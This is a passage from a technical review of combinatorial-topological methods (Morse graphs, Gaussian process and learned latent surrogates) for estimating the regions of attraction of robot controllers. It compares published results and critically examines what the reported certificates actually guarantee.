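None of the seven results is a certificate, because the arrows depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant. The method also does not bound the simulator's numerical integration error, and the images include no allowance for the difference between the simulator and a real robot.

The attractors in the pendulum graph are clearly separated, which suggests that the constant was well below what one could easily prove. For the slightly different pendulum of Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, a constant with a simple proof would merge nearly everything on a grid of this size.

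*Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (Rivas, Kalies and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Lipschitz rule on two systems, each with two state variables. It scored each computed set by its overlap with a reference set, which was computed on a grid from the true equations. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In a model of two genes that switch each other off, the rule gave the right number of nodes, and its regions of attraction scored 1, but its attractors scored only 0.444.

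For an oscillator, the constant was so large that the whole graph merged into one node, although the reference had four. The overlap was 0.964 for the region of attraction but 0.094 for the attractor, so the computed attractor was about ten times too large. As with the car, the region can score well even when the computed attractor is nearly useless.

Rigorous bounds are available when the map has a known formula. *Topological-numerical analysis of global dynamics in the discrete-time two-gene Andrecut-Kauffman model* uses them on a uniform grid for a model with two variables. A proof for the simulated pendulum also seems feasible, at least for a continuous policy whose weights are known. In 1995, Mischaikow and Mrozek enclosed the images of about 700,000 cells for the Lorenz equations, more than ten times the number of cells in the pendulum's grid.

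### How the cost grows with dimension

The acrobot's grid has 16 times as many cells as the pendulum's but is much coarser. If Vieira and colleagues divided all variables equally, the pendulum's grid has 256 cells per axis, each 1.4° wide in angle, while the acrobot's 1,048,576 cells allow only 32 per axis, each more than 11° wide. The acrobot runs were also longer, at roughly 1,000 and 2,000 steps per cell for its two controllers, compared with 100 for the pendulum.

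Keeping the pendulum's resolution would be far more expensive:

| State variables | Cells at 256 per axis | Cells at 2 per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65,536 | 4 |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 8 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 16 |
| 12 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4,096 |
| 67 | 2 × 10¹⁶¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

At 1,000 steps per cell, the acrobot would need 4.3 trillion steps instead of 1.1 billion. Describing a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) takes 12 variables, and describing a humanoid robot can take 67.

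For 67 variables, even two cells per axis are too many. A computer that simulated one run from the centre of each cell, at a billion runs per second, would need about 4,700 years. Simulating from the corners would take far longer, since the grid has 3⁶⁷ corners (about 9 × 10³¹). The result would also be of little use, because the grid would separate only the lower and upper halves of each variable's range. Vieira and colleagues warn that with only two subdivisions, the whole state space may appear as one attractor.

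In a later study, Vieira and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a few hundred runs, which reduces the amount of simulation but not the number of cells.

### Adaptive grids and symmetry

The 2022 experiments used uniform grids, which put most of their cells in regions where nothing recurs. CMGDB can instead start with a coarse grid and subdivide only the recurrent cells. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* also uses subdivision to test doubtful nodes. If the graph is a valid outer approximation and a node disappears when its cells are subdivided, those cells contained no invariant set.

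Subdividing only the recurrent part can require far fewer cells than a uniform grid. Suppose the recurrent part of a system with four variables covers 1,000 cells at every resolution, as it might around a resting position. Each halving of the cell width splits these into 16,000 smaller cells. Going from 32 to 256 cells per axis takes three halvings and 48,000 new cells, whereas a uniform grid would need 4.3 billion.

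But this sharpens only the attractor. The cells along the edge of a region of attraction are mostly not recurrent, so the certified region hardly grows unless the program subdivides them too. In four dimensions the edge is typically three-dimensional, or higher-dimensional if it is fractal, so each halving multiplies the number of edge cells by at least 8, compared with 16 for the full grid. Adaptive grids would also have helped little with the car's linear controller, because 74% of its cells were recurrent. With 67 variables, halving a single cell along every axis produces 2⁶⁷ pieces.

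Recent direct computations still involve few variables. The 2025 tests of the Lipschitz rule used two, and adaptive and sparse grids were left to future work. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics* includes a direct computation for a three-variable population model. *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* extends the method to systems with impacts, including a bouncing ball and a rimless wheel (a spoked wheel used as a simple model of walking). Its sampled maps are not rigorous outer approximations either.

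The largest recent example has four variables, the same number as the acrobot. In their 2026 work on symmetry, Rivas and colleagues ran CMGDB directly on a system with one scalar and one three-dimensional vector. The run took 1,011 seconds and produced 164 nodes. Four of these had the expected Conley indices. The other 160 had trivial indices, so they may well be artefacts.

Rotating the vector in this system only rotates the trajectory that follows, so the analysis needs just the scalar and the vector's length. The computation took 1.8 milliseconds with these two variables instead of four. The same idea reduces one part of a quadrotor's motion, the tilt of its thrust, to a single variable and 128 cells. Rivas and colleagues calculate that an equally fine grid over all 12 variables would have 2⁸⁴ cells.

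This shortcut requires the controlled robot to have an exact symmetry that is known in advance. An off-centre battery or a policy that reacts differently to left and right could break the symmetry. *MORALS* trains an encoder to find a few variables to put on the grid, so it does not need a symmetry.

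## Experiments with models fitted to data

Most of the computation for a Morse graph goes into simulating a run from every corner of a grid. A surrogate model, a function fitted to a modest number of recorded runs, can be used to compute the images of the grid cells instead. It predicts the robot's state after a time τ from any starting state, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The recorded runs can start anywhere, so they can also come from a real machine, which nobody could place at 65,000 prescribed starting states.

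Sound bounds on the images of cells then prove statements about the surrogate. These statements apply to the robot only if the arrows also account for the model error ρ, and Theorem 1.4 does not give the amount of data needed to make ρ small enough.

### Fitting a Gaussian process

In their second study, Vieira and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a type of model that estimates its own error. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution in which the values at nearby states are strongly correlated and the values at distant states are not. Each coordinate of the closed-loop map gets its own model. After N runs with starts x₁, …, x_N, whose end values in that coordinate are y₁, …, y_N, the prediction at a new state x is a normal distribution with

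mean μ(x) = β + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − β)

variance σ²(x) = s²(1 − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x))

Here β and s² are the mean and variance before any data, K contains the correlations between the observed starts, and k(x) contains the correlations between x and each of those starts. With a single run whose start has correlation c with x, the mean is β + c(y₁ − β) and the variance is s²(1 − c²). At the observed start, c is 1, so the mean equals the observation y₁ and the variance is 0. Far from it, c is close to 0, so the mean is close to β and the variance is close to s².

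The correlation function encodes an assumption about how smooth the map is. Vieira and colleagues chose one from the Matérn family, which allows fairly rough functions, because learned policies can have kinks.

The two boxes described earlier determine the arrows. One encloses the predicted images of a cell's corners, and the other is a confidence box around the predicted image of its centre. With two state variables and a confidence level of 95%, each side of the confidence box is 2.24 standard deviations from the prediction.

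If the uncertainty is too large, one can collect more runs and refit the model. The new starting points can be spread over the whole state space or concentrated in the region of attraction of interest. Concentrating them requires less data, because an uncertain prediction matters only where it could change which attractor a cell leads to.

### Fewer steps, some false positives

For the pendulum with the linear controller, Vieira and colleagues began with 300 random runs and a confidence level of 12.5%, which gives boxes about a fifth as wide as at 95%. This first analysis produced the false positives mentioned earlier, which covered 2% of the state space. They then added ten runs inside the goal's region and along its boundary and refitted the model, and did this 90 times. With the resulting 1,200 runs, they could raise the confidence level to 95%, and no false positives remained.

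The final surrogate model found 91% of the goal's region using 120,000 simulation steps. The direct method of Vieira and colleagues used 55 times as many steps (6.6 million) and found 97%, missing about a third as much of the region.

These are the results for all the systems that both methods analysed:

| Robot and controller | Region found, direct | Region found, surrogate | Steps, direct | Steps, surrogate |
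|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear | 97% | 91% | 6.6 million | 120,000 |
| Mountain car, learned | 100% | 100% | 6.6 million | 3,000 |
| Lunar lander, time-optimal | 100% | 79% | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Steered car, learned | 100% | 100% | 520 million | 10,000 |
| Acrobot, linear | 96% | 100% | 1.1 billion | 100,000 |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 99% | 100% | 2.1 billion | 2.5 million |

The paper describes the saving as two to four orders of magnitude, but it ranges from a factor of about 3 for the lander to 52,000 for the steered car. The count of 100,000 steps for the linear acrobot also looks too low. Its 1,000 runs lasted 14 seconds each, which would be 1.4 million steps at the hybrid's 0.01 seconds per step. With that count, the saving would still be a factor of nearly 800.

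The results tables omit the learned pendulum policy, although the paper lists it among its test cases. This is unfortunate because the direct method had done best against the Lyapunov network in that case. The surrogate found the whole region for a drone that moves only up and down, but the drone's model was trained on 100 runs that all reached the goal.

For the steered car, the second study gives the size of the attractor, which the first did not. With one-second runs the attractor is again shaped like a torus, but with 40-second runs it shrinks to 0.008% of the state space. This makes the perfect score for the region of attraction much more meaningful.

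For both acrobot controllers, the fitted model gives a single node, a small set around the goal, whereas the direct method found a second node above it. By Bhat and Bernstein's theorem, either the controllers are discontinuous somewhere or the fitted model has missed a recurrent set, and we cannot determine which from the 100% score.

The worst false positives came from the lunar lander, where the surrogate wrongly included between 1% and 22% of the state space. The lander's state is its height, speed and mass. Its controller lets it fall freely and then fires the engine at full thrust until touchdown. The goal is to touch down at zero speed with any mass in a given range, so the goal states form a line rather than an attractor. A lander that fires slightly too late can pass very close to this line and still crash.

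More data did not fix the errors, which Vieira and colleagues attribute to this mismatch with the Gaussian process's assumptions. They report no false positives for the direct method on the same lander, so the Gaussian process fit seems to be at fault.

An engineer would not have known about any of these errors without the reference region. For the pendulum, computing that region took far more steps than the surrogate saved.

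### What 95% confidence covers

The 95% confidence level in these results applies to each cell centre separately. If the Gaussian process's assumptions hold, the true image of any given centre has a 95% chance of lying in its confidence box. An engineer needs confidence that all the arrows are right at once, because a region of attraction depends on every path from every cell in it.

On an illustrative grid of 64 by 64 cells, if each of the 4,096 boxes has a 5% chance of missing, the expected number of misses is about 205. Correlation between neighbouring cells does not change this average, but it makes the misses cluster, so one fitted model may have none while another is wrong over a whole patch of the state space.

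A miss does not always remove an arrow, because the box around the corner images may still cover the true image, either by itself or after rounding to whole cells. But a single missing arrow can produce a false positive.

A joint guarantee for all the centres would have required boxes only about twice as wide. Dividing the 5% equally among 4,096 centres allows each a 0.0012% chance of missing, so the chance of any miss is at most 5%, however the misses are correlated. The boxes would then extend 4.5 standard deviations instead of 2.24. Vieira and colleagues chose confidence at single points for its efficiency.

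Even with wider boxes, nothing would bound the map between the centres.

### A joint guarantee in one dimension

Batko, Gameiro and colleagues (2022) fill both gaps in *Identifying Nonlinear Dynamics with High Confidence from Sparse Data*. They split the permitted 5% chance of error equally. They allow half for the chance that the confidence regions fail at one or more test points, and half for the chance that the map is steeper than a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the map's value can change between test points. For sufficiently smooth Gaussian processes, the probability that a random draw is steeper than L falls roughly like e^(−(L/b)²) for some constant b, so a large enough L makes that probability as small as needed.

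With a probability of at least 95%, the resulting graph is an outer approximation of the whole map, and everything computed from it holds, including the Conley indices. Batko and colleagues also prove that the image bounds become as tight as desired with enough data and small enough cells, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

The examples are functions of one variable and need few observations. For 0.3 arctan(8x − 4) + 0.5 on the interval [0, 1], eight data points and 512 cells establish two attractors with 95% confidence. For 3.15x(1 − x), whose typical trajectories eventually alternate between two values, four data points are enough to prove that a period-two orbit exists.

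In the second example, with 2,048 cells, the method finds the orbit at 95% confidence but not at 97.5%, because the wider intervals merge it into a larger set. Batko and colleagues recovered it at 97.5% by making the intervals narrower near the orbit and wider elsewhere, which left the joint probability unchanged. A similar allocation for a robot would put the tightest boxes along the edge of the goal's region.

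The weak point is the Lipschitz constant L. The theory guarantees that a suitable L exists, but its value depends on constants that Batko and colleagues could not compute. They used L = 8 in every example, which they knew was at least twice the true value because they had chosen the functions themselves. This check is impossible for a robot whose dynamics are unknown. The guarantee also assumes that the true map is a typical draw from the fitted process, whose parameters are estimated from the same few data points. Batko and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the 95% figure applies to random draws from the model, and nothing definite follows about the system that produced the data.

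The two studies also make conflicting smoothness assumptions. The Lipschitz bound needs a correlation function that is four times differentiable, whereas Vieira and colleagues deliberately allowed less smooth ones to suit learned policies. Wider boxes alone would therefore not be enough to extend the joint guarantee to robots.

### A step count that joins two methods

A table in *MORALS*, the later paper on compressed state spaces, could mislead readers who compare these methods. It lists the Morse graph method at 97% accuracy on the linear pendulum with 120,000 steps, but no single method in the two earlier studies achieved that combination. The accuracy matches that of the direct method, while the step count matches that of the Gaussian process.

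The direct method needed about 100 times fewer steps than the Lyapunov network for comparable accuracy. The surrogate needed about 5,600 times fewer but found noticeably less of the region. The paper therefore overstates the saving when it says that the Morse graph method needs 6,000 times fewer data points than the network for a comparable estimate.

### Learning the pieces instead of using cubes

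In *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of cells by letting a neural network choose their shape. Using a Gaussian process does not change the number of cells.

Gameiro and colleagues simulate the system from a large sample of initial states until the trajectories settle, and group the end states into clusters, one for each attractor. They label each initial state with the number of the cluster it reached, and train a network with one hidden layer to predict this number from the initial state. The network is piecewise linear, so it divides the state space into polytopes. They constrain its weights so that these polytopes are parallelotopes, which are slanted boxes, because the fastest software for computing homology works on cubes.

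If the prediction stays within a tolerance ε of the number k at all corners of a piece, the piece joins the estimated neighbourhood of attractor k. The remaining pieces form an uncertain region between the attractors. For each system, Gameiro and colleagues trained 100 networks and counted a success when the resulting Conley indices were correct. The table compares the average number of learned pieces with the smallest uniform grid of cubes that gave the correct indices:

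| System | Variables | Cubes | Learned pieces | Successful networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed points, curved boundary | 4 | 81 | 33 | 98% |
| Ellipsoidal boundary | 2 | 121 | 23 | 40% |
| Ellipsoidal boundary | 3 | 1,331 | 115 | 18% |
| Ellipsoidal boundary | 4 | 14,641 | 571 | 6% |
| Ellipsoidal boundary | 5 | 161,051 | 2,852 | 4% |
| Biological model with two fixed points | 6 | 46,656 | 331 | 97% |

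For the ellipsoids, the number of cubes grows as 11ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, while the number of learned pieces grows as about 5ⁿ. This is a large improvement in five dimensions, but at that rate a humanoid robot with 67 variables would still need about 7 × 10⁴⁶ pieces. The 331 pieces for the biological model come from a network that Gameiro and colleagues consider too small. A larger network averaged 2,631 pieces, still about 18 times fewer than the cubes.

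The reduction is in the number of cells, not the number of simulations, since training used 1,000 to 100,000 labelled starting points. For the four- and five-dimensional ellipsoids, the labels came from the known attracting neighbourhoods instead of simulation. This labelling method would not be possible for an unfamiliar robot.

The low success rates matter less than they seem to, because training takes little compute and one can keep the networks with the lowest error on test data. Gameiro and colleagues suggest trusting the indices if all networks with error below some level give the same ones. Applying this rule correctly cast doubt on the results for a system with three attractors arranged in concentric rings. Apart from a final clamp on its output, the constrained network is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so it cannot represent the middle ring properly. But the rule can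 fail, because a network can reach a low error while missing an attractor with a small basin. In one example, one of the four attractors was reached from fewer than 4% of the starting points.

This method uses no arrows, so it does not check that a piece labelled k maps into other pieces labelled k. The result is a well-organised classifier, and Gameiro and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for it. One could use its pieces as the cells of an ordinary Morse graph and bound their images. None of the test systems is a robot controller.

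### Fitting a system that switches

Rivas and colleagues presented a third kind of surrogate at a conference on learning and control in June 2026. It is a switching system, which follows one of several simple differential equations depending on the state. Many machines behave like this, for example when a motor reaches its limit.

Fitting such a model is difficult because the equations and the assignment of data points to them are both unknown, and each depends on the other. Rivas and colleagues fix the equations and assign data points to them with a semidefinite program, then fix the assignment and use a linear program to find the coefficients that minimise the total absolute error. They alternate between these steps. Both are convex optimisation problems, so a solver finds the best answer to each, but the alternation may still settle on a poor combination. Rivas and colleagues then use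 a classifier to draw the boundaries between the equations, and integrate the fitted system from the corners of each cell.

They tested this on the two systems already mentioned in connection with the Lipschitz rule. In the two-gene model, called the toggle switch, each protein decays at rate 1 and forms at rate 5 if the other protein's level is below 3, and at rate 1 otherwise. The oscillator is a variant of Van der Pol's, with a repelling equilibrium inside an attracting cycle. Both experiments used 50 trajectories of 10 time units, a time step of 1 and a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The scores again measure overlap with the reference sets:

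| Quantity | Lipschitz rule | Gaussian process | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle: nodes (reference 9) | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Toggle: two attractors | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.108, 0.066 | 1, 1 |
| Toggle: saddle-like set | 1 | 0.026 | 0.663 |
| Toggle: their regions of attraction | 1, 1 | 0.385, 0.552 | 0.980, 0.996 |
| Oscillator: nodes (reference 4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Oscillator: attracting cycle | 0.094 | 0.932 | 0.972 |
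| Oscillator: repelling equilibrium | 0 | 0.174 | 1 |
| Oscillator: region of attraction | 0.964 | 0.973 | 1 |

The Gaussian process did badly on the toggle switch because it assumes a smooth map, and the toggle switch's velocities jump at the thresholds. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows near the jumps and creates spurious nodes. It did much better on the oscillator, whose velocities are continuous.

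The comparison favours the switching model. Both test systems are switching systems of the type it fits, and it received the velocities along each trajectory, which the Gaussian process did not. The Gaussian process was also used without its extra sampling, which Vieira and colleagues consider crucial for avoiding false positives. Rivas and colleagues note that extra sampling or a shorter time step would help the Gaussian process.

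Rivas and colleagues prove that their graph becomes an outer approximation of the true map if one widens every image by a bound δ on the error, where δ must be less than half the diagonal of a cell. They do not measure δ. On the toggle switch's grid it would have to be below 0.033, and a short calculation shows this is unrealistic. Two states just above (3, 3), on opposite sides of the line where the protein levels are equal, move to about (4.3, 1.7) and (1.7, 4.3) within one time unit. If the fitted model misplaces this line even slightly, its error at some states is about 3.6, a hundred times the limit. The good scores for the toggle switch therefore do not follow from the theorem and are evidence about only that example. The oscillator has no such jump, so a proved bound is more plausible there.

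### What finite data can certify without a known Lipschitz bound

Finite data cannot certify any attracting block if we know only that the true map is continuous, because the map could have a narrow spike between any two observed starting points that sends the state out of the block. A single observed run can disprove a proposed block if it starts inside the block and ends outside it.

Random tests can still show with 95% confidence, as with the 300 random starts earlier, that fewer than 1% of a block's states leave it in one step. This bound does not apply to the next step, because trajectories gather near the attractor, which may lie entirely within that 1%.

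Finite data can, however, certify a conditional statement. Suppose every state in a block is within a distance r of an observed start, and every observed image lies at least m inside the block. Then the block is an attracting block for every map that agrees with the data and has a Lipschitz constant below m/r, a threshold that comes entirely from the data.

For arctan(4x), the block [1, 2] is divided into seven equal cells, with one observation at the centre of each. Every state is within 1/14 of an observation, and the observed images are at least 0.34 inside the block, so the threshold slope is about 4.8. The steepest slope between neighbouring observations is only 0.18. A trajectory could escape from the block only if the map were at least 26 times steeper than this somewhere. An engineer can judge whether the physics allows that more easily than whether a robot is a typical draw from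 a Gaussian process.

On the pendulum, the surrogate needs 55 times fewer runs than the direct method. By the same calculation, however, its certificate requires a stronger assumption about how steep the true map can be between runs. If the surrogate's 1,200 runs were spread evenly over the state space, some states would be 0.18 from the nearest run. For a block whose observed images lie 0.25 inside it, the threshold would then be about 1.4. The direct method uses 65,536 cells. If there are 256 along each axis, no state is more than 0.027 from a simulated corner, and the threshold rises to about 9.

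## Experiments in a learned low-dimensional space

A grid over 67 state variables is too large to compute at any useful resolution, whether the images of its cells come from a simulator or a fitted model. But when a humanoid robot is standing up, those variables do not all vary freely, because its controller coordinates the joints. Engineers have even built walking controllers around simple inverted-pendulum models. *MORALS*, a third study by Vieira and colleagues, therefore trains a neural network to compress each state into two numbers and then computes a Morse graph on a grid over them. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024.

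### Three networks and a small grid

The method trains three networks together. The encoder E turns a state x into a code E(x), which is a point in the latent space. The decoder D turns a code back into a state. The latent dynamics g predict the next code from the current one. The training data are pairs of states, x and f(x), cut from recorded trajectories. Training minimises a weighted sum of three average squared errors:

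- ‖x − D(E(x))‖², the error in reconstructing the current state
- ‖f(x) − D(E(f(x)))‖², the error in reconstructing the next state
- ‖g(E(x)) − E(f(x))‖², the error in predicting the next code

The last error is the difference between two codes for the next state. One comes from encoding the current state and then stepping in the latent space, and the other from letting the robot step and then encoding the result. An encoder that gave every state the same code would make this error zero but would be useless, and the two reconstruction errors prevent this.

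*MORALS* illustrates the reduction in cells with a system of N variables. The first variable follows the map arctan(4x), and the others halve at every step. For twelve variables, dividing the first into five intervals and each of the others into three gives 5 × 3¹¹ cells, or about 886,000 (the paper reports about two million). In the learned two-dimensional space, about 2,000 cells were enough to find the two attractors. An ideal encoder for this system would keep only the first variable, since the others don't affect the outcome.

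The codes always lie in a square from −1 to 1, but parts of the square may correspond to no real state. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the cells that contain the code of a sampled state, plus their immediate neighbours. They draw arrows with the Lipschitz rule from their first study, applying g repeatedly to the corners of each cell.

The humanoid's Morse graph has twelve nodes, more than are needed to predict success or failure, so Vieira and colleagues merge them into three groups. The success group contains the bottom nodes where successful recorded trajectories end. The undecided group contains every node above one of these. The failure group contains the rest, from which no path leads to the success group. The humanoid has one success node, four undecided nodes and seven failure nodes.

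### Precision, recall and the base rate

Vieira and colleagues measured the method's precision and recall on held-out trajectories. Precision is the share of starting states labelled successful that really are, and recall is the share of successful starting states that get the label. A certificate would need 100% precision but could have low recall.

For the humanoid, whose policy was trained with soft actor-critic, precision and recall were both 91%. For a three-fingered robot hand pushing a cube, a system described by 96 variables, precision was 90% and recall was 97%. The hand's data came from a real machine, so this is one of the few tests of these methods outside simulation.

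These scores are less impressive than they look, because both policies succeed from 80–90% of all starts. Labelling every start a success would therefore already give a precision of 80–90% and a recall of 100%. *MORALS* reports such a case for the humanoid. With three latent dimensions instead of two, the method returned the whole valid latent space as the region of attraction, and scored 89% precision and 100% recall. The two-dimensional analysis was only two percentage points more precise.

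The share of failing starts that the method wrongly labels as successes is more informative. If b is the base rate, P the precision and R the recall, this share is

bR(1/P − 1)/(1 − b)

The last column of the table applies the formula to the published scores, using both ends of each range of success rates:

| Robot | Variables | Success rate | Precision | Recall | Failing starts labelled as successes |
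|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% | 1–3% |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% | 2–7% |
| Humanoid | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% | 36–81% |
| Hand, pushing | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% | 43–97% |
| Humanoid, limited speed | 67 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% | 27–50% |
| Hand, lifting | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% | 54–100% |

The method clearly works on the pendulum and the cart-pole, where it catches nearly all the failures. It misses a large share of failures on the robots with too many variables for a direct grid. The best evidence that it learned something about a complex robot is its 78% precision on the humanoid with limited speed, well above any success rate in the stated range. Its 65% precision and 100% recall on the lifting task suggest that it again labelled every start a success, which would give those scores if 65% of starts succeed.

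Vieira and colleagues also restarted every training run that yielded fewer than two attractors. This partly explains the finding that each robot has separate success and failure outcomes. It also means that the method, as tested, could not have shown that a policy always succeeds.

### Stricter bounds and extra labels

A larger Lipschitz constant L should remove false positives caused by loose handling of the grid. On the humanoid, doubling L reduced recall from 91% to 56%, and quadrupling it reduced recall to 48%, but precision rose only to 92%. If the test starts were the same throughout, quadrupling L removed roughly half of the false positives and about half of the correct labels. Most of the remaining errors probably come from differences between g and the robot, which the larger balls do not cover because they account only for what g might do between the corners of a cell.

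An optional fourth loss uses the recorded outcomes to push apart the codes of successful and failed final states. *MORALS* calls this loss's effect minimal, but the loss reduced the pendulum's recall from 85% to 59% and the humanoid's scores from 91% and 91% to 82% and 76%. The lower humanoid scores are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 89%, because they would require more false positives than there are failing starts. The humanoid tests therefore cannot all have used the same starts, and the two-point advantage over the empty answer is uncertain.

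### Camera images instead of states

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to image sequences, for robots that have cameras but no direct measurement of their full state. It first reduces each image to a black-and-white silhouette of the robot. An encoder then compresses several consecutive frames into one code, because a single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving.

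The training adds a loss that pulls together the codes from trajectories with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. This makes the encoder partly a classifier and can make it very sensitive near the boundary of a region of attraction, where two almost identical initial states may have different outcomes.

The table gives their results for five simulated systems. The F-score, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision and recall into one number:

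| Robot and controller | F-score, two latent dimensions | F-score, three latent dimensions | Precision, three | Recall, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, learned | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Cart and pole, linear | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Cart and pole, learned | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot, learned | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pendulum, linear | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

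The third latent dimension helped in every case. The F-score is a poor guide here, because labelling every start as a success would score between 0.89 and 0.95 on a humanoid that succeeds 80–90% of the time. Aladin and colleagues scored 0.84, but their result is far more useful because the three-dimensional analysis produced no false positives on the humanoid's test starts. The graph can also distinguish kinds of failure. For the cart and pole, it has one bottom node for a pole that falls to the left and another for a pole that hangs straight down.

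The method did much worse on noisy images. When Aladin and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid's images and retrained the networks, the F-score fell to 0.26 in two latent dimensions and 0.30 in three. They attribute the drop to the decoder, which could not reconstruct noisy images well. They give only F-scores for this test, so the drop could come from false positives, missed successes or both.

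The paper describes an attractor's region of attraction as all the cells with a path to it, and calls the result "a formal guarantee". This "some path" rule guarantees nothing, since a cell with a path to the attractor may also have a path to failure. The near-perfect precision suggests that such cells were rare in the tests or that the software uses a stricter rule than the one the paper describes.

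Aladin and colleagues also chose the number of latent steps per arrow, 12, to get a readable graph with few attractors. The number of attractors in the graph is therefore weak evidence of how many attractors the robot has.

### When a latent certificate applies to the robot

The theorems in *MORALS* concern the latent dynamics g, and would hold even if g modeled the robot poorly. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not provide a conservative estimate" of the true region of attraction, which they attribute to randomness in training the networks. But removing the randomness would not guarantee a conservative estimate, because a fixed encoder and a fixed g can still misrepresent the robot's dynamics.

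A condition that connects the two is missing. The derivation below comes from the definitions rather than from a published paper, although Rivas and colleagues use a similar theorem by Bailon and colleagues.

Let the state space X be compact, let f send X into itself, and let f, E and g be continuous. Let N be an attracting block for g with margin ε, and let M be its preimage, the set of all states in X whose codes lie in N. Suppose that

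‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖ < ε for every state x in M

Then M is an attracting block for the real closed-loop map f. If x is in M, its code E(x) is in N, so g(E(x)) is at least ε from any point outside N. The code of the robot's next state, E(f(x)), is less than ε from g(E(x)), so it is in the interior of N. Because E is continuous, the states whose codes lie in the interior of N form an open subset of M, so f(x) is in the interior of M. M is also compact because it is a closed subset of X.

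The same argument extends to the whole region of attraction. If the latent error is at most γ everywhere, one can widen the image of each latent cell by γ before drawing the graph's arrows. The codes of every real trajectory then follow a path in the graph. If every path from a cell ends in N, every robot state with a code in that cell ends in M.

In the full state space, the margin of M is at least (ε − γ)/L_E if the latent error is at most γ and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L_E. Leaving M requires the code to move by at least ε − γ, and moving the state by some distance moves the code by at most L_E times that distance. The bound therefore allows only small simulator errors when the encoder is very sensitive.

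For example, suppose a system has two variables, with x₁ between −3 and 3 and x₂ between −2 and 2. At each step, x₁ becomes arctan(4x₁) + cx₂ and x₂ halves. If the encoder keeps only x₁ and the latent dynamics are arctan(4z), the latent error is |cx₂|, which is at most 2c. The latent block [1, 2] has a margin of 0.326. With c = 0.1, the error is at most 0.2, so the block carries over to the full system. With c = 0.2, the error can reach 0.4, and the state (1, −2) leaves the block because its first variable becomes 0.926. The larger block [0.5, 2] still carries over, since its margin of 0.554 exceeds 0.4.

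### Average error and worst error

The condition bounds the same error that the third training loss penalizes. Training makes the average squared error small over recorded states, but the condition requires the error to stay below the margin at every state in M. A small training loss also means little unless it is compared with the margin, because dividing all the codes by 100 would make both the error and the margin 100 times smaller.

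Compression also puts a lower bound on the prediction error. If two states have the same code but their next states have different codes, the learned map g makes the same prediction for both. Its error on at least one of them is therefore at least half the distance between the two next codes, however long g is trained. An engineer can use such pairs to disprove a proposed latent certificate without knowing g.

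Errors in g can also accumulate, because both latent methods train g on short steps and then apply it many times to draw one arrow. If each step has an error of at most γ₁ and g has Lipschitz constant L, the error after m steps can reach γ₁(1 + L + … + Lᵐ⁻¹). For example, if L were 1.2, the error bound after the 12 steps in *V-MORALS* would be about 40γ₁.

### What the code leaves out

Even zero latent error does not guarantee that the robot is safe. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a cart that balances a pole on a track. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on its own state and the applied force, so the latent dynamics can be exact.

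They simulated two runs with the same initial pole state but different cart states. The codes were identical throughout, but the cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other. No monitor that receives only the codes and the applied forces could distinguish the runs. The transfer condition does not apply here because f does not map the state space into itself. If the state space ends at the edge of the track, the cart leaves it.

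Hidden variables are less of a problem if they settle on their own. Mootz and colleagues prove that, in that case, a latent safety certificate holds for the physical system after subtracting one amount for the latent error and another for how much the true level of safety can vary among states with the same latent code.

To compare these deductions, they trained 60 encoders that compress the four variables of the cart and pole into two numbers. Half were trained with an extra term that made the cart's position recoverable from the code. With this term, the latent error was slightly larger on average, but the variation in safety among states with the same code fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 m of cart position to about 6 cm. The estimated guarantee was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term and for none of the others. These figures come from sampled states, so they can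 be used to compare encoders but not to certify them.

For a robot that has to reach a goal, the encoder must therefore preserve whatever distinguishes success from failure. Otherwise, an attracting block M may contain every state that shares a code with the goal, including some that are clearly not successes.

### Attempts to bound the latent error

The transfer condition must hold at every state in a high-dimensional set, so checking it on a grid brings back the problem that the encoder was meant to solve. The humanoid's training data contain 326,384 pairs of states. If each of the 67 variables ranged from 0 to 1, some states would be at least 1.7 away from all of that data, wherever the samples were placed. A Lipschitz bound over such distances would be useless. The humanoid visits only a small part of this space, but restricting the certificate to that part requires proving that the robot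 stays there.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define the same encode-and-step error and use it to transfer Lyapunov functions from a latent space to the original system. For a cart and pole with a two-dimensional code, they estimated an error of 0.0183 by checking a grid of states. Their Lyapunov function can change by up to 25.6 times the change in the code, so even this small error weakened the guarantee considerably. For starting states where the function was at most 6.71, they could conclude only that it would fall to about 3.13, although simulated trajectories converged much further. They note that this isn't a rigorous verification, because they approximated the sets over which they measured the error.

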